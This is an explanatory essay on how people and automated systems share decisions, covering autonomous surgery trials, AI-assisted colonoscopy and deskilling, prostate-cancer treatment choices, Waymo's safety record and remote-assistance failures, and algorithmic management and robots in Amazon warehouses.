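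Those organs were dead, however. The team changed the robot's starting position and added red dye to look like blood, and the robot coped with both. But dye doesn't flow out of a nicked artery and hide it, as blood can. Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are Coming* repeats the Guardian's point that such tests leave out breathing, movement and running blood, and reports that John McGrath, a British expert in robotic surgery, thinks clinical use is still a long way off.

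### Live rabbits

In September 2026 Yee and colleagues, some of whom work for the Seoul company Rosota, posted a study that used a learned system in live animals. They wanted recordings of ordinary surgery, in which surgeons hold the instruments themselves and nobody normally records the instruments' movements. The team fixed small sensors to the instruments, and a surgeon practised and performed appendix removals on four live rabbits. This produced 849 usable recordings totalling 135 minutes.

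The team trained software on the recordings and used it to control two robot arms in four other rabbits. Each time, the surgeon placed the instruments and handed over control. In three rabbits, the robot then grasped the appendix, lifted it and cut it with an electrosurgical instrument, which heats tissue by passing a current through it. This took 15 to 34 seconds, and the surgeon did not touch the controls. In the fourth rabbit, one arm was in an awkward position and a safety limit stopped it before the software could act, so the team finished the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week of observation.

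The robot held its instruments steadily. An instrument that enters through a small hole has to pivot around that hole, or it will strain the wall of the abdomen. While the software controlled them, the instruments stayed within 0.84 millimetres of the pivot point. The arms exceeded the team's 5-millimetre alarm limit that day only when a person was steering them. The person may have been doing more difficult things with the arms, so the comparison isn't fair, but the result fits STAR's advantage in consistency.

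The software was much worse at identifying the stage of the operation. The team had divided the procedure into four phases and built a program to recognise the current one from the video, but in the live rabbits its answer matched the surgeon's only 24.6 percent of the time. The surgeon therefore pressed a key to indicate the phase. In earlier simulations, the robot reached the appendix and closed its jaws on the tissue safely in 81 percent of trials when the software was given the correct phase, but in only 25 percent when the phase came from a program trained on video of the demonstrations.

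This seems to strongly support the common answer, in which the machine makes the cuts and the surgeon understands the situation, though that support may not last. Yee and colleagues blame a difference between the images the program had learned from and those it saw through the endoscope in the live animals, a technical fault that better training data could fix. SRT-H had already chosen its own steps. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes software that recognises the phase of an operation in order to aim the camera. It did this throughout complete soft-tissue operations in vivo, giving the surgeon a better view and less work than a human assistant did. Aiming the camera is a sensible task to hand over early because a poorly aimed camera does less harm than a cut in the wrong place.

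Yee and colleagues also found that the usual way of testing such software can mislead. Engineers often compare the movements it predicts with those the surgeon made in recordings not used to train it. In one series of versions, the predictions became steadily more accurate while the share of simulated operations with a dangerous movement rose from 6 to 69 percent. The team therefore had to let each version act in the simulator to find out which was safe.

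Learned systems like these haven't yet been used on patients. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, notes that there have been no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in people. Some robots already mill patients' bones by themselves, but they follow a plan the surgeon has approved and don't have to work out what to do next.

### The skills of the person who takes over

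A person had to finish the operation on the fourth rabbit. If robots come to do most of the routine cutting and sewing, surgeons will get less practice at the work they have to take over when the robot stops. Bainbridge described the same problem in chemical plants.

There is little evidence on whether this happens to doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured it directly, and that study looked at colonoscopy rather than surgery. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

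Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then had the software on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

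With the software switched on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients. That is better than the 22.4 percent they found with it off, but no better than the doctors did before they had the software. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could affect the trials that made AI look useful. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, a trial that compares their results with and without AI will exaggerate the benefit.

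The patients may have changed too, however. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists and did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference between the patients, and they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The detection rate fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if their earlier rates had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

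A prospective trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

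| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Their "after" figure is hard to interpret because they had gained more than a year of ordinary practice by then, which could hide a loss of skill. Some also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors' figures are more informative, and they barely changed.

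The two studies are compatible. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. That would mean the Polish doctors had become less attentive rather than forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect this, and three months does seem a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill.

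That would be good news for a hospital whose software breaks down for a month, but it raises a doubt about Bainbridge's remedy, a short period of manual control in every shift. The Polish doctors did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, and their detection rate still fell. It is unclear whether the same would happen to surgeons, since skill at sewing depends on the hands as well as on attention and may deteriorate more slowly or more permanently.

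### Whether to operate at all

Even if a robot could remove a prostate better than any surgeon, a man newly diagnosed with early prostate cancer would still have to decide whether to have the operation. Many of these cancers grow so slowly that the patient will die of something else first, and treatment can harm him.

A large British trial called ProtecT compared the options. Between 1999 and 2009 it enrolled 1,643 men whose cancer had shown up after a blood test, and assigned them at random to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring, in which doctors keep checking the cancer and treat it if it progresses. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* gives the results after a median of 15 years, and *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring* summarises the side effects that the men reported over the first six years:

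| | Active monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men assigned | 545 | 553 | 545 |
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancer progressed | 25.9% | 10.5% | 11.0% |
| Worse than under monitoring | – | Sexual function, continence | Sexual function, bowel function |

The differences in deaths are small enough to be due to chance. Compared with monitoring, about five fewer of every 100 men assigned to surgery had their cancer spread, but more had trouble with erections or leaked urine. These figures don't apply exactly to a man diagnosed today, because more than a third of the participants had cancers that doctors would now class as intermediate or high risk, and monitoring relied mainly on blood tests, without the MRI scans now in use.

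Better data would make the numbers more exact but would not settle the choice, because the decision is value-laden. Two men of the same age with the same scan can accept every figure in the table and still choose differently, without either making a mistake, because one dreads living with a cancer that might spread and the other dreads incontinence.

Engineers could fix one set of weights for every aircraft that uses the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, because pilots want roughly the same thing and there is no time to ask them. But men with early prostate cancer want different things, and they usually have weeks to think. A program could estimate each man's risks and work out which treatment suits his weights, but he would have to supply them.

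Patients may often be poor judges of what they will want. A man who has never been incontinent has to guess how much he would mind. Software that had learned from thousands of earlier patients might predict his later regrets better than he can, and he would be sensible to listen to it. Its prediction would still be advice, as the surgeon's is, even if it were more accurate. In most legal systems, an adult who understands the consequences can refuse an operation, even one that would save his life, and even if the surgeon is certain that he is wrong.

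Consent therefore separates the patient from everyone else, rather than separating people from machines as the common answer does. A human surgeon must not operate against a patient's will any more than a robot may.

A patient's right to decide can still become a formality if someone else controls what the patient hears, as Zheng and colleagues warned about approval in general. A screen that showed only deaths would make the three options in ProtecT look nearly equal. Showing only the spread of the cancer would make monitoring look like the worst choice, and showing only side effects would make it look like the best, even though all the figures would be true. Whoever designs the screen, or writes the program that selects the figures, would have considerable influence over a choice they have no authority to make.

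The patient's values also affect how the surgeon should cut. The nerves that a man needs for an erection run close along the prostate. Cutting near the gland may spare the nerves but leave cancer behind, while a wider cut removes the cancer more surely but may leave the man impotent. The difference is only a few millimetres, about as low-level as a task can get, but it depends on the same preferences as the decision to operate. The surgeon knows about this conflict in advance, so he can ask the patient and set the margin accordingly, and he could enter the same margin into a robot's plan. The choice is harder when surgery reveals something nobody thought to discuss, such as a tumour that has grown around the nerves. The patient is then unconscious, and someone has to choose for him based on what he said before.

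## Driverless taxis and the people who answer their questions

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. The passenger chooses the destination, and software steers and brakes. City driving is much less predictable than milling a bone or clearing a mountain. A car may meet a dead traffic light, a police officer waving it through or a bus with its lights flashing. Waymo employs people in offices, some of them on another continent, to answer questions the cars send about situations the software can't resolve.

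### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
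| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The first row is based on about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Luck can't explain a gap that large, even with so few crashes. At the top of the 95 percent confidence interval, close to 9 crashes, Waymo would still have had about 85 percent fewer than human drivers.

To build the benchmark, researchers use state records of police-reported crashes. They divide the number of crashed vehicles, rather than the number of crashes, by the miles that passenger vehicles drove in the same counties, excluding freeways. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles, which is the fair rate to compare with a single Waymo's.

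The researchers then give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because human rates differ by place. The rate for serious injuries, for example, is 0.39 in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Finally, since police never hear about an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes, the researchers raise the human figure for any reported injury by nearly half (1 ÷ 0.68 = 1.47). They don't correct the other two rows, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

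Waymo produces these figures itself. Outsiders can check the crash count, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires crash reports from every operator of driverless cars, but the mileage comes from the company. In a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. They found significantly fewer crashes of all three kinds, with the largest reduction at intersections, and no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse. The current figures use the same method over nearly five times the distance, but that peer review covered only the earlier data.

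The benchmark is an average over all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Beating it shows that replacing the people now on the road would prevent injuries, but not that the software drives better than someone sober and alert. Waymo would like to compare its software with sober, alert drivers too, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. This may not matter much, because even if excluding impaired and distracted drivers halved the human rate of serious injuries, that rate would still be more than nine times Waymo's.

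Other omissions are harder to allow for. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, covers no city with much snow and has no separate figure for deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so even Waymo's mileage is too low for a useful comparison of death rates. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if an update introduces a new fault, the miles driven with earlier software are weak evidence about the cars now on the road. Waymo pools data from all software versions because separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse.

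The table also leaves out problems that don't involve a collision, such as a taxi blocking an ambulance. It covers the cars together with the people who advise them, so it can't show how well the software would do alone.

### How a car gets advice

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the work of the people the company calls remote assistance agents. When the software needs help with a situation, it sends an agent a specific question and can use or reject the answer. The agents don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio can only work if most cars don't need help most of the time.

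Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run driverless vehicles how often the vehicles need human help, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report also found that half of Waymo's agents work abroad and need only a local driving licence. None of the other six companies had agents overseas. An agent can learn American traffic rules without an American licence, but a licence would at least show that the agent had passed a test on them.

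The software in a driverless taxi determines when a person gets involved, so the arrangement depends on the software detecting the situations it can't handle. The car doesn't need approval for most of what it does, as it would with a human in the loop, and nobody is watching in order to stop it, as a human on the loop would.

Remote help also depends on having time. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo taxi in Santa Monica, California, struck a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped cars near a school. The child reported minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, gives the car's speed as 17 miles an hour before it braked. At that speed a car covers about 25 feet a second. A message takes around 0.15 seconds each way between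 a car and an American office, so the car would travel over 7 feet during the exchange, and further while an agent looked at the picture and thought. After the collision, the agent called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb.

So in a driverless taxi, the software always has to make the decision that the driver in the first section faced, with a child ahead and a lorry behind. The agents can help only with questions that can wait, and only if one of them is free to answer.

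### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but the software sometimes also sent a request for a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes this check as a precaution from the company's early days. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But as the evening went on, they sent requests faster than the agents could answer them, and some cars waited at intersections for a response.

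The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area and the company recorded 1,593 stoppages. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports that people had to retrieve stalled cars by hand at least 63 times, that one Waymo delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and that others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

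The software seems to have been capable of crossing a dark intersection. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause looked like an "operational management failure" rather than faulty software in the cars. On an ordinary day, requests for help have unrelated causes, such as a burst water main or a removal van blocking the road. These problems rarely happen at the same time, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. In a blackout, hundreds of cars send the same request within a few hours. Staffing based on the average number of requests will be far too low on such a day, and blocked streets were also especially harmful to the city during this blackout.

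Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, raised two further points in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Some Waymos were blocking others, so the order in which agents answered mattered. Telling the third car in a line to go achieves nothing if the first is still waiting. He also asked what a car does while it waits for an answer, since it does little harm if it can pull over but obstructs everyone behind it if it stops in a traffic lane.

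### When a machine should ask

A machine should ask a person for advice when doing so would reduce the expected loss from mistakes by more than the loss caused by the delay. Let C be the loss from a mistake, m the chance of a mistake if the machine decides alone, h the chance if it follows the person's advice, and D the loss from the delay. The machine should ask when (m − h)C is greater than D.

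This example of a driverless taxi at a dark intersection uses invented numbers. A mistake carries a penalty of 1,000 points, and each minute that the car stands in the road adds 2 points. The software makes a mistake 2 percent of the time by itself and 0.5 percent of the time with an agent's advice. Deciding alone therefore has an expected penalty of 20 points, while asking has an expected penalty of 5 points plus 2 for each minute before the answer arrives. Asking is better if the answer arrives in less than 7.5 minutes.

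Now suppose that ten agents serve the city and each answer takes a minute, so they can handle ten requests a minute. Normally the cars send six a minute and an agent is nearly always free. Then the power fails and the cars send fifteen a minute. Every minute the queue grows by five:

| Minutes into the outage | Cars in the queue | Time until a new request gets an answer | Cost of asking | Cost of deciding alone | Better choice |
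|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 minute | 7 | 20 | Ask |
| 10 | 50 | 6 minutes | 17 | 20 | Ask |
| 13 | 65 | 7.5 minutes | 20 | 20 | Either |
| 20 | 100 | 11 minutes | 27 | 20 | Decide alone |
| 60 | 300 | 31 minutes | 67 | 20 | Decide alone |

Asking an agent starts as the safer choice, but after 13 minutes the queue alone has made it the worse one. The agents and the software still perform as well as they did at the start.

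The problem is even worse than this, because a car that joins the queue also delays every car that asks after it. With ten agents, one extra request adds six seconds to each later car's wait until the queue clears. If another 900 requests arrive over the next hour, that adds up to 90 minutes of waiting, a loss of 180 points for an answer worth 15. Most of these cars therefore shouldn't ask, even in the first few minutes, when they would still get a quick reply. A car can't work this out from its own situation, so someone has to manage requests across the whole fleet.

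The penalty for delay depends heavily on where the car waits, as Smith's question suggests. If the penalty were 0.2 points a minute at the kerb instead of 2, asking would remain worthwhile for up to 75 minutes, ignoring its effect on the queue. The penalty also depends on whose delay the designers count. A passenger who sits at an intersection for ten minutes is annoyed, but a patient waiting for an ambulance stuck behind the car may die. If the designers include only the passenger's time in the formula, the car will ask far too often.

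Waymo's main remedy fits this analysis. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at the company, told San Francisco's supervisors that it can now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark signals no longer need to ask an agent. A person makes one decision about all the dark signals in the area, instead of agents making hundreds of separate ones. This is closer than the old arrangement to the common answer, in which people set the rules and machines apply them. But a single rule won't fit every intersection. During the blackout, police officers were directing traffic at some of them, and a car that treated such an intersection as a four-way stop might ignore an officer's signal.

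### School buses and the wrong answer in Austin

When an American school bus stops to pick up children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars began breaking this rule, at first entirely because of software errors.

Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its engineers had programmed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses, which is sensible in most traffic. An update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other vehicles would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on past the extended stop arm. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this and no collisions. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected cars so that getting out of the way no longer took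 priority over staying stopped.

The software ranked two goals in the wrong order, which affected its decision about whether to roll forward a few yards. The filing doesn't mention any question sent to a remote agent. Remote assistance offers little protection against this kind of error, because software won't send a question when it assigns high confidence to a wrong answer.

Austin's school district counted 19 violations in which Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that in one of them, the car drove past just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

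On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus loading children on the other side of the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the event from video. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved again. Nobody was hurt.

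The car acted correctly until it got the agent's answer. The agent was plainly wrong, but the designers also bear responsibility because they let one mistaken word override a correct stop.

A wrong "No" could have killed a child, whereas a wrong "Yes" would have kept the car waiting perhaps a minute behind a bus that was about to leave. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software puts the chance that a bus is loading at 95 percent and that agents answer correctly 98 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such buses, 950 are loading, and the agents wrongly say "No" about 19 of them. The other 50 are not loading, and the agents rightly say "No" about 49. So 19 of the 68 "No" answers, or 28 percent, are about a bus that is loading children. If the penalty is 1,000 points for passing a loading bus and 2 points for waiting another minute, driving on after a "No" has an expected penalty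 of about 280 points. The car should therefore keep waiting, even though the agent is more accurate than the software.

Software should treat a human's answer as one more piece of evidence and weigh it against what the cameras show. The companies told Markey that their cars already do something like this and would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's report cites the Austin case as grounds for doubt, and the doubt seems justified. A car can certainly reject advice that would send it into a pedestrian its sensors detect. But it sends a question because its own reading of the scene is uncertain, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer on that point. As a result, the car relies too much on the person, whereas in the usual form of automation bias the person relies too much on the machine.

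The violations continued after the software fix. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, so it is unclear how many began with an agent's wrong answer and how many with the software.

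It is hard to establish whether human drivers are any better. Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record with school buses is perhaps ten times worse than theirs. Another rough calculation suggests the opposite. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey estimate of 39.3 million illegal passings in a year, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, which gives about 12 passings per million miles. Waymo's known violations are far rarer than that. But many of those miles are driven on freeways or at night, where drivers don't meet stopped school buses, and many of Waymo's violations may have gone unrecorded, since few districts have as many cameras on their buses as Austin. A fair comparison would use the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the driver fails to stop, and neither calculation does.

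### Drivers who only watch

A remote agent learns of a problem only if the car sends a question. Someone in the driver's seat could in principle notice when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision. Most people experience automated driving from that seat today, because the assistance systems in ordinary cars require the driver to supervise.

Trent Victor, who later co-wrote Waymo's crash studies, worked with colleagues at Volvo Cars to test how well people supervise an automated car. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes their test-track experiments, in which drivers had to supervise a car that steered and braked by itself and nearly always drove well. After about half an hour, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation would not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the obstacle while looking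 straight at it.

The car's reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, so inattention in the usual sense can't explain the crashes. Telling drivers beforehand about the system's limits and their own responsibility didn't prevent the crashes. The researchers concluded that the drivers had seen the obstacle but had not understood that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

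Bainbridge worried that people can't keep watching a display on which nothing happens. The Volvo result is more troubling because these drivers were watching and it didn't help. Each driver met the staged event only once, so the 28 percent figure doesn't estimate how often supervisors crash on real roads. But half an hour of good driving was enough to make drivers expect the car to keep driving well, and ordinary owners have months of it. A better system gives its supervisor less reason to expect a failure. Waymo's cars have had about one serious crash per 90 million miles, so a person could sit in them for a whole career without seeing one.

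For this reason, putting a driver back in every taxi might not make it safer. Waymo does use trained specialists behind the wheel for some of its testing. They probably do better than the Volvo drivers, since looking for faults is their job.

### Where the cars may run

Waymo makes the first judgement about whether driverless taxis should be on a particular road when it decides that a version of its software is safe enough to release. Neither the software nor the agents decide this. Waymo's crash data show how the cars compare with human drivers, but the company acknowledges that they don't settle whether the software is safe enough. Someone still has to decide what comparison is good enough, and for whom.

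Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school. According to Koopman, Waymo refused. The crash data make the refusal defensible, because some passengers would otherwise have ridden with human drivers, who injure more people per mile. A parent could accept those figures and still think it wrong for a company to keep running cars past school buses while it works on a repair. The passengers gain most from the service, while the children at the bus stop bear a risk without being asked. Engineers therefore can't find the right weight by asking the users, as they could with the F-16 pilots.

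California regulates driverless cars at the state level, so San Francisco can question Waymo's managers at a hearing but can't regulate the cars itself. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April, four months after the blackout. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless vehicles, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave it. The rules also set training standards for remote agents and let the department limit a company's fleet size, speed, locations or operation in bad weather.

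The department used that kind of power in November 2026. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymos drove into a freeway construction zone on 5 November and that another tried the next day to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News, 2026) notes that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar errors and had already taken corrective action. On 11 November the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

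Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone incidents had involved no collisions or injuries. The crash benchmark leaves out freeways, so officials had no crash rate to use and had to judge the danger to road workers from a few near misses. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem, and the department will decide what evidence is sufficient.

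## Warehouses where software gives the orders

In a large warehouse, software usually decides which item a worker should handle next, where it should go and how long the job should take. The worker does the walking, gripping and lifting. This nearly reverses the common arrangement, in which people decide and machines do the physical work. Researchers call it algorithmic management, in which software assigns work, measures how people do it, and rewards or penalises them for the result. Companies that send couriers and drivers their orders through an app work the same way.

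People still work alongside robots in Amazon's warehouses. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reports that the company runs more than a million warehouse robots and employs more than 1.5 million people overall. Many of the robots carry whole shelves to a person, who puts items in or takes them out.

### How software sets the pace

Computers are well suited to assigning warehouse work. One warehouse can hold more than a million different products. Once managers have decided to fill orders quickly and with little walking, working out who should fetch what is a calculation. It is like planning the dispatcher's twelve deliveries in the first section, but far too large for a person to do.

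Workers scan the items they handle, and the software records the time of each scan. It can use the gaps between scans to calculate a worker's rate and detect when she has stopped. France's data-protection authority described three such measures in a 2023 decision about Amazon's warehouses there. One flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, a possible sign of carelessness. The other two recorded pauses of one to ten minutes and of ten minutes or more.

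A worker can lose her job if her rate is too low. According to a letter from an Amazon lawyer to US labour officials, which The Verge published in 2019, the company's software tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors, though the company said supervisors could override it. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in little more than a year. It has since changed how it counts idle time, so the details may now be different.

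On a delivery platform, the app offers a courier orders, tracks her phone and collects customer ratings. The worst penalty is deactivation, when the platform closes her account, but she can lose income long before that. In 2021, Italy's data-protection authority found that the delivery company Foodinho's software scored riders and let those with high scores book shifts first. In Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), some platform workers said that bonuses and ratings had pushed them to accept orders for unsafe work.

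A worker's measured rate also depends on things she doesn't control. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon's robotics division, reports that people shelve small items quickly but slow down when an item is large or when they have to crouch or use a stepladder.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker averages 300 items an hour over the year and the target is 280. Her weekly figure has a standard deviation of 20, because some weeks the software gives her bigger items and lower shelves. She will miss the target in about 16 percent of weeks. If the software dismisses anyone who misses it three times in 13 weeks, she has about a 34 percent chance of losing her job in any quarter, even though she works equally hard every week and her average is 20 items an hour above the target.

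A supervisor might notice that a worker has been handling heavy boxes all week. The software also has this information, because it assigned the boxes, but it won't make allowance for them unless someone has configured it to. Managers choose the target, how often workers may miss it, and what counts as an excuse. They therefore still make the high-level decisions, and the software applies those decisions to workers who had no part in making them.

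### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was far easier to make a computer play draughts or do an intelligence test as well as an adult than to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move about. Moravec's paradox is that what is easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse. He argued that natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people use them without effort and don't notice how much is involved. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels difficult, but it may require less computation.

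Amazon keeps its warehouse stock in fabric compartments packed with unrelated items, with elastic bands across the front to hold them in. When a person putting a book away feels it catch on something, they tilt it and try again. Earlier robots had no sense of touch, and Fortune (2025) reports that when they met a soft barrier, they either stopped or smashed through it.

In 2015 Amazon held a contest for robots that picked items from shelves. According to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016), a person could do a harder version of the task about 400 times an hour with few errors. The best robot managed about 30 an hour and failed 16 percent of the time.

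Ten years later, Amazon's Vulcan, the robot that Hudson and colleagues describe, had stowed more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse. It photographs the shelves and estimates how much room it could make in each compartment. The software then matches one of up to 32 waiting items to one of up to 52 compartments. One arm pulls the compartment's elastic bands aside. The other has a tool that Amazon compares to a ruler stuck onto a hair straightener. It slides a metal plank into the compartment to push the contents over, if necessary, and feeds in the new item from between two paddles.

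Human observers checked the outcome of the latest 100,000 attempts:

| | Share of attempts | Stowed correctly | Not stowed, no harm done | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item went into free space | 80% | 90.7% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Robot had to make space | 20% | 66.7% | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| All attempts | 100% | 85.9% | 9.3% | 4.8% |

In March 2025 the robot stowed 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243. Most of the robot's defects were items that fell on the floor. It damaged something in about one attempt in 400.

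That is a remarkable improvement on 2015, even though picking and stowing are different tasks. But the robot gets close to human speed partly by avoiding the difficult cases. The average times in the paper imply about 290 correct stows an hour when there is already room and only about 156 when the robot has to make room, excluding shelf swaps. Hudson and colleagues acknowledge that people are still faster at rearranging a full compartment. The robot makes up time by using separate machines for each part of the job, which can work simultaneously.

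The robot also needs people to prepare its items and deal with its errors. At these rates, each robot would produce a defect roughly every five minutes, and someone has to pick up the item or correct the stock record. The paper gives no defect rate for human workers, so it is unclear how much worse the robot is. Amazon's engineers designed the robot for 80 percent of the items in the warehouse. Before items reach the robot, a person takes each one out of its box, checks it for damage and sets aside anything the robot can't take, such as liquids. One person can feed three robots.

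Bainbridge warned that automation leaves people with whatever the designers couldn't automate. In these warehouses, that remaining work would also affect workers' ratings. If robots take the easy 80 percent of the work, people will handle a more awkward mix and their hourly rate will fall, even if nobody has slowed down. But Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top shelves, people would stow 4.5 percent faster and wouldn't need stepladders. Whether the workers gained would depend on whether managers then raised the target.

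### What robots could handle in 2026

The best evidence comes from studies that counted robots' failures during real work. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put a two-armed robot on a production line for electric motors. It threaded flexible cables into holes with less than a millimetre to spare and soldered them, a job people previously did by hand. In 5 hours and 10 minutes it finished 108 motors, and 322 of its 324 cable connections succeeded.

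The robot took 159 seconds per motor without interruptions, while experienced workers took 141. It had to slow down or stop whenever someone came near, which raised its average over the whole run to about 172 seconds. The workers get a ten-minute break every hour, which raises their average to about 169. The two were about equally fast in practice, but the robot left a worker free to test finished motors, as long as the worker came back every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts. The robot's manufacturer ran this trial in its own factory, and five hours is too short to show how often the robot would break down in a year.

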